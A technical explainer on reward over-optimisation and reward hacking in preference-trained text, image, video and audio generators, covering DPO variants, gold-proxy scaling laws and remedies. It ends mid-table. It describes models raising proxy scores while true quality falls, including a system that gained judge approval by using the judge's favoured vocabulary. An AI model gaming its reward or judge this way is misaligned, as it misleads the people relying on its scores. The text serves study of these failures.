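# Reward over-optimisation and loss of consistency in preference-trained generative models

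## How generators learn from pairwise judgements

Preference training is used on generative models, which produce text, images, video or sound from a written prompt. It follows pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of existing material, and aims to make the model produce outputs that people like better. People compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one in each pair, and training then makes outputs like the marked ones more likely. Developers first used the technique on language models, and most preference training for image and video generators is now adapted from methods for text.

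A well-known weakness of the technique is that it trains the model to raise a score that only approximates people's judgement. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. In images, video and sound, the parts of an output often become inconsistent with one another. For example, objects deform from frame to frame, a room's layout changes as the camera turns, or the sound no longer fits the picture. This can happen even when the judgements used for training are good, and explaining why takes a little mathematics.

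### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as preferred (the winner) and one as rejected (the loser). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than examples of expert work. Comparisons also capture finer distinctions than grades do. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the same annotators to compare videos in pairs and to grade each video from 1 to 5. A scoring model trained on the comparisons predicted held-out judgements better than one trained on the grades, at every training set size they tried. They suggest that people can often tell two videos apart even when they would give both the same grade.

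Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how quality produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output y for a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

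The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time, while a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to the score of every output for a prompt does not change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO uses this fact. The model also predicts that judges will disagree most when two outputs have similar scores. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found in a human study of summaries that two people agreed 65% of the time when the summaries came from systems of similar quality, and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse.

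A reward model is a neural network that learns to supply r. Developers often start from an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the training loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

which is small when the winner outscores the loser by a wide margin. Minimising it over many pairs gives the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable.

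To train their video reward model, Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 comparisons between videos from twelve generators. For each pair, annotators separately judged visual quality, motion quality and fit with the prompt, and they could declare a tie. The standard Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties, and a reward model trained with it gave many tied pairs large score differences. An extended version with an explicit probability for ties brought those differences close to zero. On a new set of comparisons, with ties left out, the finished model matched people's overall verdict 73.6% of the time, the best result of the four reward models tested.

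A score of this kind is a proxy reward: the quantity that training actually raises, in place of the human judgement that is wanted.

### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, a developer could train the generator to produce whatever scores highest. The standard objective adds a restraint:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the generator in training, written as a probability for each possible output. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's outputs, and it equals zero when the models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained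 on, and an unpenalised generator may collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution, and the route to it is short. Both terms are averages over the generator's outputs, so they combine into one average, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward then moves inside the logarithm, which becomes log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ). The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all outputs. Let Z(x) be its sum. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, the best generator is

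π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

or, leaving out the normalising constant, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

Ideally, preference training produces the original model with its outputs reweighted. Each extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative weight by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This factor applies even when the extra point is an error, so a small β, or in practice a long training run with little constraint on the model, requires a very accurate reward model.

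The formula also implies that an output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, take this to be the method's intent, meaning that training should concentrate the model on the better part of what it could already produce. This restriction excludes almost nothing in a language model, because such models give some positive probability to every allowed string of finite length, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. It would exclude a great deal in an image model, but only the exact solution has this property. A real network, trained by small adjustments to its weights, can end up producing images that had zero probability under the reference model, which Han and colleagues call manifold drift.

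### Direct preference optimisation

The solution cannot be used directly, because computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible output. Earlier methods avoided this by using reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator based on those scores. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

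It begins by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In words, anyone who knows the optimal generator and the reference model can work out the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The next step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the probability of the human choice, written purely in terms of the two models. The last step puts the generator in training in the place of the unknown optimum and adjusts its weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

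−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The quantity inside σ is the margin.

For example, let β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the winner's log-ratio is +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the loser's is −3, which makes it about one twentieth as probable. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474.

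Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is stronger the worse the model orders the pair. In the example, the strength is β · σ(−0.5) = 0.038. If the loser's log-ratio had been higher by the same amount, the strength would have been 0.062. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

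The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 for the winner and −6 for the loser give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474 as +2 and −3, but the winner is then only 37% as probable as before training. The formula allows this, and it happens in practice in language models, where it is called likelihood displacement.

DPO spread quickly because it was simple and worked. In the original experiments, on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the established reinforcement learning method. DPO still relies on a proxy, because the term β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, fitted to the same limited set of human choices that a reward model would have learned from. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight fall in performance late in training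 was over-optimisation. Later work, described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), found that quality rises and then falls under direct methods.

### Diffusion and flow models

DPO requires the log-probability of a finished output. For a language model, this takes almost no extra computation, because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words or word fragments the model generated. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Calculating the probability of the final image takes too much computation to do during training. Training instead uses the denoising loss, the model's prediction error on a noised image, which takes much less computation.

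In ordinary diffusion training, the developer mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to get a noised image x_t, where t is the noise level. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

Bram Wallace and colleagues brought DPO to models of this type under the name Diffusion-DPO. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, set out the argument step by step. In place of the probability of a whole image it uses the probability of a single denoising step. The model treats each such step as a Gaussian, a bell curve around its prediction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is, apart from constants, minus the squared distance from the centre. The log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model therefore turns into a difference between two squared errors. Write Δ for the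 error of the trained network minus the error of the reference network on the same noised image:

Δ = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖²

With Δ_w for the winner and Δ_l for the loser, at the same noise level, the Diffusion-DPO loss is

−log σ( −(β/2) · (Δ_w − Δ_l) )

averaged over pairs, noise samples and noise levels. It falls when the trained network becomes better than the reference network at denoising the winner, relative to how it does on the loser. Some papers write the factor ½ and others absorb it into β, so a value of β from one paper does not carry over to another without checking.

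The substitution keeps the weakness of the original. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference network has an error of 0.20 on both images and β is 20. If training lowers the error on the winner to 0.18 and raises the error on the loser to 0.23, the margin is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474. Errors of 0.25 on the winner and 0.30 on the loser give the same loss, though the network has become worse at denoising both. There is reason to expect more trouble here than with text. A language model's probabilities must sum to 1, so whatever it takes away from a rejected answer goes to other answers, some of which may be good. Squared errors have no fixed total, so training can raise the error on the loser indefinitely without improving anything else. Fu and colleagues observed both errors rising together in an image generator.

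Many recent image and video generators are flow models, which work on a similar plan with a simpler path. The noised sample lies on a straight line between the data and the noise, x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₁ is pure noise. The network predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from data to noise, and generation follows that direction backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. A little algebra shows that the squared error in the noise equals (1 − t)² times the squared error in the velocity. Liu and colleagues used this identity to turn Diffusion-DPO into Flow-DPO. With Δ now standing for the difference in velocity error,

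Δ = ‖v − v_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖v − v_ref(x_t, t)‖²

the Flow-DPO loss for a pair is

−log σ( −(β_t/2) · (Δ_w − Δ_l) ), with β_t = β(1 − t)²

The factor (1 − t)² follows from the derivation, but it did harm in practice. It shrinks towards zero at the noisiest steps, so the tie to the reference model is weakest there. Liu and colleagues compared this version with one that keeps β constant, counting how often each beat the model from before preference training on a standard set of prompts. The derived version won 88% of comparisons on visual quality and 91% on motion quality, but only 28% on fit with the prompt. With a constant β, the figures were 91%, 81% and 68%. The judge was the same reward model that had labelled the training pairs, so the percentages are better evidence of what happened to its score than of what viewers would think. The quality rating on VBench, a public benchmark, also favoured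 the constant β. It fell from 84.4 to 81.5 with the derived schedule but was 84.2 with the constant one. These results are a reason not to rely too heavily on guarantees that come from the derivation.

### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas group-relative reinforcement learning has the generator produce new outputs throughout training and so needs an automatic scorer to judge them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced the original method, GRPO. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with Flow-DPO's, extended it to flow models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of samples and the scorer rates each one. A sample's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation; scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 give advantages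 of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how an output compares with others for the same prompt, which removes the need for the second network that earlier methods trained to predict the generator's expected score. Training then makes the steps that led to above-average samples more probable and those that led to below-average samples less probable. It ignores any incentive to change a step's probability beyond a set ratio in one round, and it subtracts a KL penalty with weight β. Once the starting noise is fixed, a flow model's path is fixed too, so there are no alternative steps to make more or less probable. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little random noise at each step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of samples unchanged. Because the reward arrives only when the image is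 complete, every step gets the same advantage, which leaves open the problem of credit assignment, or working out which part of an output earned the reward.

### What counts as over-optimisation

Showing that training has gone too far requires a measure other than the score that training raises. Aouad and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward from a gold reward, which is the human judgement that training is meant to serve or, in many experiments, a larger reward model that stands in for it. They define over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower gold reward. They treat KL divergence as a budget, since a generator that may move further from its reference model has more room to reach that regime. Wahi offers a practical test, which is whether the proxy score rises between two points in training while an independent assessment of the task falls.

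Reward over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means a better output. Reward hacking is slightly different, and means gaining proxy reward through features that do not make the output better. The two do not always occur together, because reward hacking can happen without anything getting worse. Wahi describes a system whose instructions were automatically revised using an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate on a criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favourite vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Papers on image and video generators mostly use "reward hacking" for both. In the Flow-GRPO paper, for instance, Liu and colleagues use it for a reward that rises at the cost of image quality or diversity. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026),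 lists reward gaming and specification gaming among the other names in use.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to compression. People judge an output by many criteria, but a reward model reduces these to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. Training then favours whichever of those outputs is easiest to produce. It also moves the generator towards unusual outputs, where the reward model's scores are least reliable because it was trained on few such examples.

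An imperfect proxy does not have to cause a decline, though. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Optimising it is harmless because it still ranks every output correctly, even though all its scores are wrong. Errors matter only if they lie in the direction training takes. Researchers have measured the full rise and subsequent fall in quality as language models are trained. The evidence for image and video generators is often rougher. For example, Liu and colleagues report that excessive training with Flow-DPO seriously damaged their video model even as the model improved on particular dimensions, and that they prevented this by training only a small set of additional weights.

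### Consistency, alignment and variety

Three properties that can get worse are easy to confuse. Internal consistency is agreement between the parts of one output, such as its frames, views or objects, or its sound and picture. Prompt alignment, which some papers also call consistency, is agreement between an output and its prompt. Variety is how much the outputs for one prompt differ from each other.

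Suppose the prompt asks for a dog barking in a yard. A clip of a cat whose meows match its mouth movements is internally consistent but has the wrong content. If the clip shows a barking dog whose mouth opens half a second after each bark, it matches the prompt but is internally inconsistent. A generator that answers this prompt every time with the same brown terrier beside the same fence may produce clips that are each consistent and well aligned, and still have lost its variety.

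Researchers need to measure consistency separately from quality and fit with the prompt. In *AV-GRPO*, a study of models that generate sound and video together, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) score the quality of each stream, its fit with the prompt, and the synchronisation between the two streams. Only the synchronisation score depends on both streams. The researchers point out that two streams can each be plausible and still depict different events. They also note that synchronisation is easier to achieve for a steady scene than for one with frequent visible events, so a better score may only mean that the scene was easier to match. For silent video, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, likewise report temporal consistency separately from text alignment and visual quality.

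A generator can lose variety without losing image quality. In one Flow-GRPO experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an image generator without a KL penalty on PickScore, a reward model built from human comparisons of images. Image quality did not fall, but the outputs converged on a single style, and different random starting points led to nearly identical pictures. A reward that scores images one at a time could not have revealed this change, because each picture was as good as before. Training with the KL penalty preserved the variety.

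Internal consistency, by contrast, is a property of a single output, so a reward could in principle reflect it. Whether the reward does so in practice depends on what the scorer evaluates.

### Why separate scores can loosen the match

In a hypothetical example, a generator produces short clips, each with one sound (a bark or a meow) and one picture (a dog or a cat). The reference model produces bark with dog 45% of the time, meow with cat 45%, bark with cat 5% and meow with dog 5%, so 10% of its clips are mismatched.

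Now suppose one scorer only hears the clips and prefers barks, while another only sees them and prefers cats. The total reward is 1 for a bark plus 1 for a cat. A Bradley-Terry model would give these values if people who heard only the sounds chose the bark over the meow 73% of the time, and people who saw only the pictures chose the cat over the dog equally often. A barking cat therefore scores 2, a barking dog or a meowing cat scores 1, and a meowing dog scores 0.

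The formula π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) gives the ideal result of training. At β = 1, the two matched clips each have a weight of 0.45 × 2.718 = 1.223, bark with cat has 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.369, and meow with dog stays at 0.05. The weights sum to 2.866, of which mismatches account for 0.419, or 14.6%. At β = 0.25, the same calculation gives bark with cat in three clips out of four.

| | Bark + dog | Meow + cat | Bark + cat | Meow + dog | All mismatches |
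|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Trained, β = 1 | 42.7% | 42.7% | 12.9% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 12.4% | 12.4% | 75.2% | 0.03% | 75.2% |
| Trained, β = 0.25, with 1 added for a match | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% | under 0.01% | 5.3% |

Training succeeds by its own measure, raising the average reward from 1.00 in the reference model to 1.11 at β = 1 and 1.75 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, 88% of clips contain a bark and 88% contain a cat, up from 50% in each case, so either score on its own would show a large improvement. Both scorers are accurate, since people do prefer the barks as sounds and the cats as pictures. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar example in which the reward includes a spurious component. A generator has three possible outputs with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02,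 and stronger optimisation shifts it towards the rare third output because that output happens to trigger the spurious component. The barking cat can arise without such a component, simply because the reward adds up judgements of parts.

Separate scores have this effect only when the best-scoring parts do not belong together. If the viewers had preferred dogs, the favourite sound and picture would have matched, and mismatches would have fallen to 0.4% at β = 0.25. In one statistical sense, training also preserves the model's association between sounds and animals. The odds ratio, which is the product of the two matched probabilities divided by the product of the two mismatched ones, is 81 both in the reference model and after training at either value of β. A sum of separate scores cannot change that ratio. It only shifts probability towards the combination with the highest total, which here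 is a mismatch.

The remedy in the last row of the table adds a term that depends on both parts, giving 1 extra point if the sound fits the picture. Matched clips then score 2, the same as the barking cat. Because the scores are equal, training keeps the reference model's ratio of 18 matched clips to 1 barking cat, and 5.3% of clips are mismatched. A smaller β would not reduce mismatches much, because the scores are tied at any β. Giving 2 extra points for a match instead of 1 would reduce them to 0.1% at β = 0.25. The term therefore has to be worth more than a generator can gain by combining parts that do not belong together.

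Real scorers are seldom as isolated as the listeners and viewers here, but developers have good reasons to separate them. Liu and colleagues found that when their model based all the scores on a single summary of video and prompt, the same video could get a different visual quality score depending on its prompt. They redesigned the model so that visual and motion quality depend only on the video, then trained the generator on the plain average of the three scores. Each score still draws on the whole video, so a deforming object can lower them. Joint generation of sound and picture separates the scorers further, using one for audio and another for video. For this task, Xu and colleagues add a synchronisation score to the scores for quality and prompt alignment, all on the same standardised scale. Whether giving synchronisation equal weight is enough depends, as with the barking cat, on how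 much a mismatch can raise the other two scores.

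## Language models whose score rises while their quality falls

Over-optimisation in language models usually has a simpler cause than in the barking cat example, where both scorers were accurate. The reward model overrates some outputs, and training moves the generator towards them. Researchers had often seen this, but measuring it carefully takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

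### The gold-and-proxy experiment

The gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, marking the answer it scored higher as the winner. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of these labels, then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They could check the gold score at every stage, whereas a real project would have to ask people again.

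The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. For this, the researchers used PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, mostly without a KL penalty. They tracked the gold score against d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

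Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two curves fitted the gold score R well, counting the original model's average as zero:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strong the decline is. This β is unrelated to the one that weights the KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The score returns to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so it is hard to push best-of-n sampling far enough to lose all the improvement.

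It is easier to over-optimise with reinforcement learning. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the height of the peak is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20 and falls back to zero at about 148. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a training run reaches such values if it continues long enough.

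Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial rather than deriving them, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One riddle from the experiment illustrates the scores. The prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, by proxy score, was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a tornado, at 0.90 and −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.95 and 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many. The example also shows a weakness of the set-up, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, and few people would. The experiment measures how far the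 proxy departs from the gold model, so it leaves out the gold model's own departures from human judgement.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise each follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. The expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score multiplied by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), a factor of one half if the two variances are equal. The expected gold score therefore rises less than the proxy score, but it still rises whenever the proxy score does.

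The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will score longer answers higher however long they get, even when readers find them too long. They attribute the decline mostly to such failures, and β measures how severe the failures are.

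This fits the results for proxies of different sizes. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size, while β shrank steadily as proxies grew, so a larger proxy gave a later and higher peak. More preference data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

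The KL penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it was in effect equivalent to stopping training early. Training with the penalty settled at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings, and a small penalty helped more in later experiments with several reward models.

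Others have since reproduced the basic curve on different models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall under PPO with OPT models, using a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy of 1.3 billion.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of preference dataset size. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, after repeating the experiment with newer and larger models.

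Their reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log n). Picking the best of n produces a KL divergence of about log n, so even with a perfect judge, a divergence of K could raise the gold score by only about σ√(2K). This accounts for the early rise with √KL. The amount of training data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed roughly σ√(2 log 2M) however far the generator moves. (The exact version multiplies M by the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.) The smaller limit applies, so the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K).

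To test this, the researchers used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, growth in line with √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Under this law, returns diminish very quickly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

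The slow growth is better established than its exact form. In the same test, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it did slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a generator. They tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the 8,192 answers by the formula π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), and a real training run can depart from that formula.

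### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to watch and it is less clear what over-optimisation would mean. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the quality of the outputs. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries of 256 new posts to the summaries in the dataset.

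The study compared three losses, all functions of the margin that DPO uses. DPO's loss, −log σ(margin), keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − margin), reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. IPO's loss, (margin − 1)², rises again once the margin exceeds 1. The study trained models with each loss at seven values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, where a smaller β means a larger KL budget.

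Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, under all three losses. Runs with large KL budgets peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, with large divergences and signs of over-optimisation almost from the start. IPO declined less than the other two losses, and showed little or no decline with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

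Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the results do not favour either of the two. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Google's Gemma 2 on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. All the models were small, and GPT-4 is only a substitute for human readers.

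Length was a likely cause of over-optimisation, since people tend to choose longer answers and DPO exaggerates this tendency. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive compression into a single score. In the summary experiment, the smaller models relied on length much more than the larger ones. But correcting DPO for length did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

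### How DPO over-optimises without a score

DPO is derived from an objective whose KL penalty covers every output the model could produce. The DPO loss uses only the outputs in the dataset, so it does not control which other outputs gain probability when those lose it.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does too. The trained model can therefore give A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, or 5%, 5% and 90%, with the same loss. In the second case, 90% of its answers are C, which no one has judged.

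This can happen without conflicting votes. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the more usual case in which each answer appears in only one pair. With a single vote, the data look the same as if the winner beat the loser every time. The Bradley-Terry model represents certainty only as an infinite difference in reward, so the loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero. The winner can keep an arbitrarily small probability, with nearly all the rest going to answers outside the data. In this idealised setting, where training can adjust each answer's probability separately, a larger β slows the process but does not change the outcome.

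A real network cannot adjust each answer separately, so these results show what the loss permits rather than what a given model will do. Rafailov and colleagues tested for the same tendency in a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After training on a single preference between two paths, the network gave substantial probability to paths absent from the data, under all three losses and all three values of β they tried. The results for DPO varied considerably between runs.

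DPO's implicit reward is therefore a proxy that the training data only partly determine. In reinforcement learning, a developer can score the model's new outputs with a second reward model during training. Basic DPO generates no outputs while it trains, and the usual training statistics are a poor guide to output quality. In the summary experiment, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was closely related to the win rate.

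### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training when quality peaks. In principle this requires no extra computation, and the early peaks in the summary experiment suggest that it would often save some. Finding the peak is difficult, because a developer has to evaluate intermediate versions of the model with people or with a judge that played no part in training.

The law from Aouad and colleagues implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an extra 2.3 of KL divergence. The law is less helpful for choosing the budget for a first run, because it also depends on how informative the comparisons for one prompt are about other prompts, which is hard to measure.

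Stopping early can only keep the best result a given reward model allows. Collecting fresh judgements on the language model's new outputs and retraining the reward model on them could raise that limit. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would add 2.5 to a peak of 1.8. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. Fresh judgements also cost money, so most of the other remedies use existing data.

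### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models trained on the same data will give similar scores to ordinary answers, but their scores for strange ones may differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used these differences as a warning. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance.

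Suppose five proxies give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and give another answer 2.4 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2.4, because of a single outlying score. The second answer has the higher minimum, 2.4 to 1.9, and also the higher mean after subtracting the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 2.4 to 1.88.

The experiment followed the gold-and-proxy design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. The researchers also ran it with a quarter of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human judges. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score of best-of-n sampling over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation, but the plain mean still over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

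Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to achieve the same stability, which considerably reduced its final score. A small KL penalty therefore seems useful once the reward is harder to exploit, although Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone was no better than early stopping.

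An ensemble protects against an error only if at least one member doesn't share it. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels may all overrate the same answers, such as long ones, leaving no disagreement to act on. Five reward models also take about five times the computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* proposes a design that takes less computation, in which one network has three output layers that each give their own score, and reports that it too counters the decline seen under standard PPO. Sharing most of the network also saves memory, but presumably makes shared errors more likely.

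### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. In DPO, an output's reward is β log z plus a constant, where z = π/π_ref is the factor by which training has changed the output's probability.

The χPO method replaces log z with z + log z in the DPO loss and caps very large margins. This is equivalent to adding a second penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of z itself over the trained model's outputs. If rewards range from 0 to R, z can reach about e^(R/β) under the KL penalty alone, but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

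They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. In one version, the reference model gives a safe answer, which has a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 5%. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. A fourth answer, also worthless, makes up the remaining 40%. If neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, there is no way to tell from the data which one is good. The table gives the ideal result of training at β = 0.1 when the learned reward ranks the two rare answers in the wrong order.

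| | Safe answer | Excellent rare answer | Worthless rare answer | Fourth answer | Average true reward |
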